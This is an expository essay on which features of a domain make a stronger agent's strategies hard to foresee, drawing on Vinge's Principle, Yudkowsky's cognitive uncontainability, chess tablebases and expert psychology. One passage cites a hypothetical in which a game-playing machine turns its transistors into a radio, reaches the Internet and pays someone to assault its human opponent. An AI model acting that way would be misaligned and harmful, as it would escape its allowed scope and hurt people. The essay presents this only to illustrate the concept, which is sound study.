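# Which features of a domain make a stronger mind's strategies hard to anticipate

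## What it means for a strategy to be hard to anticipate

When one agent is better than another at a task, the weaker one often cannot predict what the stronger one will do, though this varies by task. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, and can list in advance every good move that opponent might make. In chess, the same person loses to a strong program, often to moves they never considered. AI researchers care about this difference because they build systems that outplay them, but it arises between any two minds of unequal ability.

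A domain is a kind of task, together with the actions it allows and the rules, known or unknown, that determine what those actions do. The observer is the person or group trying to anticipate the stronger agent. A domain's search space is the set of all action sequences or designs that someone could try in it.

### Vinge's Principle and its limits

An author cannot give a character a cleverer plan than the author can devise. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this limit when he tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge's recollection of this opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment.

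Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, must fail to predict at least some of its moves.

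The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which the definition rules out. The proof supports only the claim that nobody can predict such a system's specific actions precisely and every time. Yampolskiy grants that prediction better than chance remains possible, and such prediction can be very good and still fall short of perfect. A club player might guess 39 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and lose because of the other one. Vinge's Principle implies that the observer will miss something, but not how often or by how much, and both differ between domains such as tic-tac-toe and chess.

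*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines two degrees of predictability for an observer who has watched an AI act in one environment and must predict what it will do in a changed one. The AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because the AI would certainly judge some alternative better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Kasparov is not strongly predictable to a novice throughout a game, but he is weakly predictable, because the novice knows he will not leave himself open to checkmate on the next move if he can avoid it. The novice should be slower to rule out a queen sacrifice, since Kasparov may have a reason for it that the novice has not seen.

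Arbital's version of the principle also covers only prediction "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running it. A reader of the entry objected that a person could do the same computation on paper, given absurd amounts of time. That is true, but it barely weakens the principle, because the person would still have to carry out Deep Blue's search. Running a copy is still a useful precaution where it is possible. It requires an accurate copy of the domain as well as the agent, which is easy to get for a chessboard but hard to get for a stock market.

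Yampolskiy cites two results from computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour, and Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility concerns programs whose behaviour one can learn only by running them. Both apply to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so they cannot explain why greater ability should make a program's behaviour more surprising. They also don't distinguish one domain from another.

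Finally, the principle does not apply to domains where the observer can already play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe is the standard example. Chess endings that computers have completely solved are another, if the observer can consult the solution.

### Vingean uncertainty

Someone who cannot predict a mind's moves may still know where they will lead. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew it would choose moves that led towards positions it classified as won. Arbital's term for this is Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure that it will reach its goal.

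In one thought experiment, an observer plays against Deep Blue and, at each of its turns, puts a probability on every legal move. An observer with no idea which move is coming can give each of 20 legal moves 5% and be well calibrated, meaning that events given 5% happen one time in twenty. This takes no chess skill. A skilled observer would give more than 5% to the move Deep Blue actually plays. A second machine, RandomBlue, chooses its moves by lottery, using exactly the probabilities the observer gave for Deep Blue. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines in any position, yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

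An unlikely move widens the difference between the outcomes the observer expects against the two players. If RandomBlue plays a move the observer thought poor, its random choice has probably produced a poor move, and the observer should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays the same move, its search rated that move above every alternative, including the one the observer thought best. The move is probably better than it looked, so the observer should expect to lose sooner.

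The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If an observer's forecasts for the two machines are identical at every turn, the forecasts for whole games, and so for results, must also be identical. An observer who still expects to lose to one machine and beat the other is therefore inconsistent. Arbital attributes this to the observer's lack of logical omniscience, the ability to work out everything that follows from one's own beliefs.

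A short calculation shows the inconsistency. Suppose that at each of forty turns the observer assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that would lose the game. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from the observer's probabilities, avoids all of these moves with probability 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13%. Deep Blue hardly ever plays one. The observer assigned them 5% because they couldn't tell which moves were blunders, not because they believed Deep Blue blunders every twenty turns.

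Elo ratings rank chess players by their results. When two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99. An observer who plays an opponent rated 800 points higher can therefore be almost certain of losing.

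The natural measure for the moves is surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened, in bits. A move given a 5% probability has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, a little more than that of four fair coins all landing heads. Forty such moves add up to about 173 bits. If one treats the 0.99 as the chance of a win, the win has a surprisal of about 0.014 bits.

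Near-certainty about the result is a prediction that can fail. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, believing that Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on final positions in which he wins, so a draw or a loss counts against the belief. This prediction depends on knowing what Kasparov wants. An observer who does not know an agent's goal can predict less, but can still infer some things. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They could guess that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, and that someone intelligent designed it, without knowing what the power was for.

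### Three grades of surprise

People call a strategy surprising on quite different grounds, and the grounds matter when one compares domains.

A strategy is unforeseen if the observer did not think of it beforehand or gave it a very low probability. The observer may still see its merit as soon as it appears, as chess players do with a combination they overlooked.

A strategy is unrecognised if the observer would not judge it to be good even on seeing it, before the result comes in. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates this with a person of the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Such a person might not think of running cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but could understand the idea. A sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation and no working machine, would not look to them like a way to cool anything. To see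 its point, they would need to know how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure, and that electricity can drive a compressor. They are held back by not knowing these facts rather than by slow thinking, so another year with the drawing would probably not help.

An unexplained strategy is one that the observer cannot explain even after seeing it succeed. If someone switched the air conditioner on, the medieval observer would feel the cold air and concede that it worked, but would be unable to explain it until someone taught them the physics. An observer can also accept a strategy they cannot explain, as many chess players do when they trust a move because a strong engine chose it.

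### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky calls domains that leave room for such strategies "rich." A domain is rich relative to our own intelligence if its search space is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if we cannot easily conclude from its known rules that some event is impossible or some goal out of reach.

A domain can be too large to search completely and still have rules that firmly limit what any strategy can achieve. Nobody can search chess to the end, but its rules make it impossible for a king and a single bishop to checkmate a lone king, however good the player is. Even a beginner who cannot foresee any of a grandmaster's moves can be certain of this. Such guarantees are rarer outside games, because the list of possible actions is open-ended and some of the rules are unknown.

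Yudkowsky sketches a spectrum of richness that runs from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games, through tic-tac-toe as people play it in the real world, the human brain and the Internet, to the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a physical player can also distract the opponent, offer a bribe or alter the board, so correct play no longer guarantees a draw. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an extreme example, in which a machine makes its own transistors act as a radio, gets onto the Internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

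Richness is a property of the domain, while Yudkowsky uses "cognitive uncontainability" for a property of the agent, in an ordinary and a strong sense. An agent is uncontainable in the ordinary sense when the observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do, so it can use strategies the observer did not foresee. A top chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but perfectly containable off it, since the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the pieces. In the strong sense, the agent knows facts that the observer lacks and can use them to build strategies that the observer would not recognise in advance as successful.

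Yampolskiy reproduces the main arguments over whether to expect the strong kind. One argument for expecting it is that we only partly understand some complicated domains, above all human psychology, where the exploits found so far often came as a surprise. Another is historical. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. The main argument against is that we know some domains well. For example, we understand chemistry well enough to say that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. A weaker argument against is that we see no alien civilisations, which suggests some limit on what the most powerful agents can do. Apart from that last argument, both sides rely on how much of a domain's causal structure the observer already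 knows. Scientific progress makes new machines such as air conditioners possible, and it also lets us rule out machines that will never work.

These ideas have been influential, although the Arbital pages on them are partly unfinished notes. The page on rich domains gives a definition and a spectrum, followed by reminders of examples still to write up. Yudkowsky ordered the spectrum by judgement, without measurements. He also claims that almost all real-world domains are rich. To make this claim precise, he stipulates, but does not derive, a chance of at least one in three that a superintelligence with more than the barest options is uncontainable.

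### How to measure surprise

What people say after an event is weak evidence of what they expected before it. One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. A Go player who has spent years studying a program's openings may sincerely feel that they seemed natural all along. People can also remember being more surprised than they were, because it makes a better story.

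Recording forecasts beforehand avoids this problem. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) includes a "watch-and-predict" experiment in which participants watched part of one match in a game new to them, paused at an early, middle or late stage, and predicted where the player would move next. The researchers then scored the pooled predictions by the probability they gave to the player's actual move. This score, the log-likelihood, is surprisal with the sign reversed. The players were ordinary people, but the same method would work for a superior agent.

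Chess researchers more often use a cruder measure, move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions from real games in which a forecaster correctly predicts the player's move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for its best model of human play, on a test set of 884,049 positions that excludes opening moves and moves made in time trouble. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would score only a few per cent.

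A forecaster's matching rate can be low because many positions offer several moves of equal value, and failing to guess which one a player will pick is no sign of being outthought. *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes on chess statistics, lists more lenient ways of comparing a player's moves with an engine's. One also counts any move that the engine values equally with its first choice. Another accepts any of the engine's top three moves, provided the move gives up no more than half a pawn. These measures are better than exact matching for studying surprise, but they still average over routine and decisive moves, so a forecaster could match most of a champion's moves and miss every one that won a game.

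None of this separates unforeseen strategies from unrecognised ones. To tell them apart, someone has to show experts the strategy before the result is known, mixed with alternatives and without saying who or what produced it, since many would defer to an engine's reputation. If no expert proposed the strategy but most rate it highly, it was merely unforeseen. If they rate it poorly and it then wins, it was unrecognised. To test whether the same experts can explain the strategy, someone can ask them again after the result and have them predict how a modified version would fare.

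Most of the evidence about surprising machines consists of anecdotes, and very little comes from studies of this kind. The best current collection is *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), which gathers 26 cases representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented by the scientists involved. The cases range from Move 37, the AlphaGo program's celebrated move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, to examples from quantum optics. The collection is good evidence that such things happen and gives rich detail about how, but it doesn't show how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising and there is no count of the runs in which a system did what everyone expected. The number of stories from each domain is also an unreliable basis for comparing domains, since it depends partly on how many people work there and how widely the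 stories spread. The paper's claim that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI goes beyond what a selected list can support.

A single case can also be hard to grade. In one of the 26, a learned controller kept the hot plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalls that the plasma physicists were "very surprised that this worked at all", and that they asked the team not to do it again because of the mechanical strain. The physicists plainly did not foresee the strategy, but nobody asked them about it in advance, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected it on paper as ineffective or only as bad for the machine.

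### The observer and the size of the gap

How surprising a move is also depends on the observer's skill. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a program that predicts human chess moves at a chosen rating, by changing only the rating on a fixed set of positions. Maia-2 picked the best move 14% of the time when set to imitate players below 1200, 44%, 62% and 78% of the time in the next three rating bands, and 89% of the time for players rated 1800 to 1999. If a strong engine had played the best move in each position, it would have surprised the weaker players most of the time and the stronger ones seldom. These percentages are not typical of chess, because Jiao and colleagues selected positions where the prediction changes from a blunder to the best move as the rating goes up.

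Simple classifiers could read relevant features of the position, such as a threat to a piece, from Maia-2's internal states with about 96% accuracy, and this hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns those states into a choice of move, raised the lowest rating band from 14% to 83%. So Maia-2 can miss a move even when it has the information that shows the move is good. This doesn't establish the same for human novices, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who fails to foresee a move could not have recognised it as good.

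Ability alone does not make an observer a good forecaster. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that Leela, a chess engine far stronger than any person, did not predict human moves well, and that its accuracy was much the same at every rating tested. Stockfish, a more traditional engine, predicted strong players better than weak ones. To predict people's moves, a forecaster has to know the kinds of mistakes people make as well as the game. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that models of human play tuned to one skill level were much less accurate at others, and that all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. An agent that stops blundering can thus become easier to predict for an observer who already knows what good play looks like. Yudkowsky points out that an AI less capable than a human overall can still surprise people if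 it searches a part of the search space that they handle badly, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind.

Yampolskiy proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted. The rule fails in tic-tac-toe, because once the observer plays perfectly, a more intelligent opponent adds no surprise. It is more plausible where the observer can still be outplayed, but this makes domains hard to compare, since a program may surprise people more in one game than in another only because it is further ahead of them there. The fairest test sets the best available human experts against agents that lead them by similar margins in each domain. A beginner's surprise at a Go program is little evidence about Go, because any competent club player would also surprise that beginner.

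## The size and irregularity of the search space

A stronger player can surprise people in Go but not in tic-tac-toe, and the simplest explanation is that Go has far more possible positions. Tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and Go are good for testing this explanation because they all have two players, no hidden information and no dice, but differ enormously in the number of possible positions.

| Game | Positions | Typical length in turns | Status in 2026 |
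|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 unfinished positions | 5 to 9 | Solved from every position: a draw |
| Checkers (8×8) | 10^18 or more | about 70 | Solved from the start: a draw |
| Chess | about 10^44 | about 80 | Unsolved, except endings with up to seven pieces and some with eight |
| Go (19×19) | about 2 × 10^170 | 150 or more | Unsolved, except on boards of up to 30 points |

The lengths are rough and count each player's turns separately. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, gives checkers 10^18 positions, while other counts are several hundred times higher. The figure for chess is also an estimate.

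Researchers call a game weakly solved if they know how to get the best possible result from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know how to do so from every position that can arise. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists checkers (2007) and Othello (2023) as weakly solved. Full-size Go is far from solved. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved the 5×5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best program had needed more than five hours. But their largest boards have 30 points, and a full-size board has 361.

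A large search space isn't enough to make a stronger mind's strategies hard to anticipate, as the game of Nim shows. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete strategy in 1901. The player writes the size of each pile in binary and leaves the opponent a position in which every column holds an even number of 1s. Piles of 3, 4 and 5, for example, are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, so the right move is to take two counters from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. With twenty piles of up to a billion counters each, Nim has about 10^180 positions, billions of times as many as Go, yet the same rule still gives a winning move whenever there is one, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't outplay someone who knows it.

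Size still matters because it stops an observer from checking every possibility. The observer then needs a shortcut, and a large domain may or may not have one. There are about 10^130 possible proteins a hundred amino acids long, but we can't tell from that number alone whether protein designs will surprise anyone.

### Building perfect play backwards from checkmate

Chess endings help separate the effects of size and irregularity. Many are small enough for a computer to solve completely, yet people understand some of them well and others not at all.

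An endgame tablebase is a table of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Ken Thompson, the co-creator of the Unix operating system, built one of the first, for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's explanation of the method:

1. The program generates every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million of them.
2. It marks with a 0 every position in which one side is already checkmated.
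3. It takes back one move from each of those positions. This gives all the positions from which a player can mate at once, and it marks them with a 1.
4. It takes back a move from each position marked 1, which gives positions with the defender to move. It marks one of these with a 2 only if every legal move leads to a marked position, since a single escape is enough to save the defender.
5. It repeats the last two steps with higher numbers until no new position qualifies.

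A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program also needs the results for those smaller endings. The attacker cannot force a win from any position that still has no number when the program finishes.

Thompson's program took half a day on a mainframe at Bell Laboratories. It numbered more than 1.7 million positions, and the highest number was 61. Each number counts the moves of both sides, so the attacker, who has the queen, never needs more than 31 moves. To play from the finished table, the attacker moves to the position with the lowest number available, and the defender moves to the one with the highest.

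### Queen against rook

At a tournament in New Jersey, Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, challenged several strong players to win this ending against the computer's defence. They failed repeatedly, though strong players had thought the ending was easy. The US champion Walter Browne was given a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, and he could not win it in 50. Friedel later had Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov try together at a computer, and they also failed, though the attempt was hurried.

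ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a longer version of the story, describes a 1983 match in which Kasparov reached queen against rook. His opponent, Viktor Korchnoi, played on to see whether the young Kasparov could win it, and Kasparov needed only about ten more moves. His knowledge was enough against a human defender, but later, even with Karpov's help, it was not enough against a defender that always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest.

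Peter Leko was 14 when he tried the ending at Friedel's house and failed. At breakfast the next morning he said he had found the method while lying in bed, and he then beat the computer without a mistake. The endgame author André Chéron had taken seven pages to explain how to win it.

These are one man's anecdotes, and Friedel does not record what Leko's method was. Still, they suggest that people could eventually explain the computer's defence, even though they had not foreseen it. The ending has a method that fits into seven pages, and a gifted teenager could work one out overnight.

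### A win in 549 moves

With seven pieces on the board, including the kings, the longest known forced mate takes 549 moves. White has a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. ChessBase (2022) explains that this count is slightly inflated, because White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves and the hard part is the ending that follows. Specialists therefore often count the moves to conversion, which is the first capture, promotion or checkmate. By that count, the seven-piece record is 517 moves, in a position that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found in 2006.

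The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé has followed these records for years in an online chess diary. In *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), a page of the diary, he gives all 517 moves and calls the play in a 330-move win found shortly before "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful". The 549-move win has 1,097 single moves, counting both sides, and Krabbé wrote that he "could never understand" at least 1,000 of them. He picked five positions from it, a hundred moves apart, and all five looked equally far from a win. He wrote that a grandmaster understands an earlier record of 262 moves no better than "someone who has learned chess yesterday".

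Guy Haworth of the University of Reading, who collects such positions in *Chess endgame records* (Haworth, 2013), was more hopeful. He suggested that the lines "can perhaps be analysed and explained in terms of some chessic principles", but Krabbé replied that he doubted it.

Friedel once visited Kasparov's training camp, where four leading analysts were helping Kasparov prepare for a world championship match, and showed them two positions from the middle of a six-piece win lasting 200 moves. White needed eight exact moves to get from one to the other. Friedel asked only which came first. After a few minutes they gave up, laughing, and said the two looked "exactly equivalent". The test was informal and used only one pair of positions, but it was a good one because the experts didn't have to find any moves. Even so, they could not tell what counted as progress.

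This is close to an extreme case of Vingean uncertainty. The observer is certain that White will win and knows the maximum number of moves it will take, but has almost no idea what the next move will be.

This is limited evidence, because White usually had more than one winning move and the table selected whichever won fastest. In Krabbé's diary, an exclamation mark follows each move that is the only one to keep the win, and only 61 of White's 517 moves have one. People rarely play the fastest win. They prefer a slower plan they understand, as Leko presumably did with the queen. The fastest win can therefore be incomprehensible even if a slower, more orderly one exists. Nobody has ruled out an orderly win for this ending, though none seems to have been found.

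### Eight pieces

Up to seven pieces, the longest win roughly doubled with each piece added, a pattern some call Haworth's Law. It implied about a thousand moves for eight pieces. In *Eight-piece tablebases*, a blog post on chess.com, Rocky64 reports that Bourzutschky had completed about 15% of the eight-piece endings without pawns, that the longest win so far took 400 moves, and that he was fairly confident there was none longer. By 2022 he had covered all the pawnless endings and found a win of 584 moves, only 13% longer than the seven-piece record of 517. Bourzutschky attributes the small increase to the crowded board, which gives more chances for captures that shorten the game.

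*Op1*, an announcement by the chess site Lichess, gives the number of legal eight-piece positions as about 3.8 × 10^16, some ninety times the number with seven. The longest known win with eight pieces is only slightly longer than with seven, though endings with pawns may hold a longer one, since nobody has calculated all of them. Lichess now offers tables for the eight-piece endings in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other. They take up 63 tebibytes and contain only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in real games. Lichess describes the complete set as "not on the horizon".

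The new tables also confirm that a single move, a bishop retreat into the corner of the board, would have given Black a draw in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts had taken about thirty years to establish this convincingly.

### Irregularity as resistance to compression

Queen against rook and the 549-move ending have the same rules, and a computer solves both with certainty by the same procedure, but only queen against rook has a written method that a person can use. This gives a more exact meaning to "irregular" in Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain. A domain is irregular to the extent that good play in it can't be reduced to rules a person can use.

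A description "that a person can use" has to be quick to apply as well as short. In one sense every tablebase is highly compressible, because a short program containing the rules of chess and Thompson's five steps can regenerate all of it. But that program doesn't help someone sitting at the board, who would have to carry out the computation.

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, offers a rough way to measure this. He had a language model write small neural networks from the rules of several games, without training them. Each network applied a short list of priorities, such as completing a line or blocking the opponent's, and then a list of exceptions for positions where those priorities gave the wrong move. A longer list of exceptions meant that the priorities had captured less of the game.

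Nim needed no exceptions, while tic-tac-toe needed 80, or 1.8% of its positions. A small version of Connect Four has 23 times as many positions as tic-tac-toe but needed exceptions for only 0.72% of them. Dots and Boxes on a tiny grid has slightly fewer positions than tic-tac-toe but needed exceptions for 13.6% of them, because the obvious rule of completing a box whenever possible is sometimes wrong. Garrido Merchán concludes that the number of exceptions depends more on a game's tactics than on its size. His figures are upper limits, since better priorities might have needed fewer exceptions.

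His results for king and rook against king show that how well rules work depends heavily on who uses them. The network's priorities brought mate closer in only 7% of positions, and it won 0.57% of its games against the most stubborn defence. Yet beginners learn this checkmate from a page or two of instruction, because they can look a few moves ahead, which the network could not do, and so need only a few principles. Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, is a similar case. Its losing positions follow a one-line formula based on the golden ratio, which anyone with a calculator can apply, but Garrido Merchán's type of network could not compute the formula and had to store the answers one by one.

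A good rule can also fail in a tiny domain. Go players learn never to fill their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Kharma and Schintke studied Go under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier position of the whole board. On a strip of twelve points, they found a win in which Black has to fill an eye and lose three stones, because the sacrifice changes which positions can recur later. The repetition rule also reduces the value of the 4×7 board for Black to 12 points, from 28 under a simpler rule. A player who had learned perfect play on that board under the simpler rule would have to relearn part of it.

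Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives a more general reason to expect irregularity. For games, size means the size of the board. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) reviews the results for checkers, which is "EXP-complete" if nothing limits the length of a game. This means that any method that can find the winner on every board needs exponentially more work as boards grow, in the worst case, so no rule as quick as Bouton's can cover checkers on boards of all sizes. The theorem does not apply to any single board, so an ordinary 8×8 one could in principle have a simple strategy that nobody has noticed, though there is no sign of one. The checkers proof of 2007 relies on a table of 39 trillion endgame positions, which Garrido Merchán notes takes up 237 gigabytes even when compressed.

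Attempts to extract readable rules from chess have also had little success. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) had a program learn short logical rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. The rules imitated a beginner better than random play did. This is a weak result, though the reason may be the learning method rather than chess.

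### Strategic depth

If a game has no short complete strategy, players can keep improving at it for a long time. *Depth in Strategic Games* (Lantz et al., 2017) describes this as climbing a ladder of strategies, one rung at a time. A deep game has many rungs between a beginner's play and perfect play. Tic-tac-toe has only a few, and most children learn to play it perfectly.

Game results can be used to estimate how many levels of skill a game has. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) define a game's depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. A 60% score corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points. They give at least 40 levels for Go, 16 for chess and 8 for checkers. Ranking the three games by size gives the same order.

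These numbers are rough, and come partly from rating lists and partly from informal estimates. The figure of sixteen levels for chess must be too low, because it would span only about 1,050 rating points. A beginner and a world champion are nearer 2,000 points apart, which makes about 29 levels. Cauwet and colleagues also point out that the definition, if applied carelessly, would rate a "game" in which the older player wins as extremely deep, although it involves no strategy. The count therefore measures how far one player can be ahead of another, and a large lead produces surprising strategies only if it comes from better choices.

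It also depends on which players exist, so *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) proposes testing games on a range of different programs. A ladder based on human results ends at the best human, so it doesn't show how many rungs lie above, which is what matters to someone trying to anticipate a stronger mind.

### The ceiling that draws impose

In some games the ladder has a known top, because a weaker player who avoids serious mistakes can always draw. Suppose the weaker player never wins but draws a share q of the games. The stronger player's average score is then 1 − q/2, which corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 400 × log₁₀((2 − q)/q). The gap is 191 points if half the games are drawn, 70 points (exactly one of Cauwet's levels) if 80% are drawn, and between 3 and 4 points if 99% are drawn. So a player who can draw four games in five against a perfect opponent has at most one level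 left to climb.

Chess may be approaching this point. Friedel asked Thompson whether a computer that had solved chess would play its first move and announce mate. Thompson said no, because he expected perfect play to end in a draw. Friedel predicts that no program will pass a rating of about 4000, because one rated slightly lower could always hold the draw. Both views are plausible, but nobody has proved that chess is a draw. Go usually has no such ceiling, because White receives compensation that includes half a point. One player therefore has to win, and a small mistake can be enough to lose.

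Draws limit the advantage a stronger player can gain, but they don't make its moves easier to predict. In a drawn position, a perfect player may have many moves that keep the draw, including some that look absurd. Thompson's program would sometimes give up its queen for a rook in such positions, because the game was a draw either way. A human master would have kept the queen and waited for a mistake. So perfect play in this sense is not always the best way to beat a fallible opponent.

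### Whether a lookup table counts as a stronger mind

During a game, a tablebase only retrieves stored answers and does not think, so its moves may not be evidence about stronger minds.

The rules of chess determine the fastest win in the 549-move ending, so it would be the same if no computer had ever found it. Any player who wanted to win that quickly, however they thought, would have to play those moves or others equally fast. The endgame table's lack of understanding therefore can't be what makes the moves incomprehensible.

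But the objection is right about how stronger minds are likely to play. A mind that cannot store every answer has to rely on patterns that hold across many positions, and people may be able to learn some of them, as grandmasters have done with chess concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. Such a mind could also choose slower, more orderly wins than those in a table. Tablebase moves therefore probably look more alien than a strong player's moves will.

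They may also make the strangest positions seem more important than they are. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, syzygy (2026) quotes a test of 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish, only one of which could consult the six-piece tables. The copy with the tables came out ahead by 1.3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.5. The test suggests that an engine can play at the highest level without looking up perfect endings, and that the endings nobody understands seldom decide a game. It doesn't show that the knowledge in the tables is worthless, because Stockfish's evaluation had already learned from tablebase data.

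## Expert habits and limited look-ahead in Go and chess

Go professionals know every rule, see the whole board and have usually studied the game since childhood, yet programs regularly play good moves that the professionals had not considered. This happens because there are too many possible sequences of moves to check, so an expert has to choose which few moves to examine and how far to follow them. With about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, there are some 729 million ways to play the next six turns, three for each side. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, there are some 240 trillion.

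An expert can miss a good move in two ways. The expert may never think of it, because it doesn't resemble the moves that usually work in such positions. Or the expert may consider it, look a few turns ahead and reject it, because its benefit comes later than that. Both kinds of move are unforeseen, but the second is also likely to go unrecognised, since the expert has already judged it bad.

### Chunks and planning depth

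In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed roughly 16 of about 25 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remember each group as a single item. They tested only three people. Later research found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, but the main result has held up.

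Chunks also guide the choice of a move, because experts associate them with plans that have worked before. The studies reviewed in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* tracked players' eyes while they looked for the best move. Players with an average rating of 2238 looked more at the relevant pieces than players averaging 1786, and the difference appeared within their first five glances. Relying on chunks is a great advantage when the best move is of a familiar type, but it draws the expert's eyes to the wrong part of the board when the best move is unfamiliar.

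Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether skilled players look further ahead than novices. Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of planning depth, and most laboratory tasks are so simple that nobody needs to plan far. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate difficulty, in which two players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. The game has about 10^16 positions, fewer than checkers. They fitted a computer model of look-ahead to people's moves and found that players searched deeper as their skill improved. Players with less time for each move searched less deeply.

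Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this result in the older debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. Someone trying to anticipate a stronger player needs both. Knowing better patterns brings more of the right moves to mind, and searching deeper corrects more wrong first impressions. A program that knows patterns no human has learnt, and also searches further, can surprise an expert through either advantage.

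### How a good move hides a better one

Experts can also miss a move they are able to find, because a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps them from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. He first gave people five puzzles that could all be solved by the same long method. Either that method or a shorter one would solve the next two, and more than 80% of people kept using the long one. Only the short method solved the last puzzle, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a control group that had not practised the long method.

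Those people had only just learnt the method, so they were not experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, repeated the test with strong chess players. They set up a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves with a "smothered mate", a pattern that most serious players learn early. The position also contained a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The researchers told the players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second version, in which a black bishop stood on a different square and the smothered mate no longer worked.

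Every player noticed the smothered mate first. All the grandmasters then found the shorter mate, but most of the other players did not. Bilalić and colleagues also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

| Level | Found the shorter mate when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible | Experts' guess for the first situation |
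|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% | 59% |

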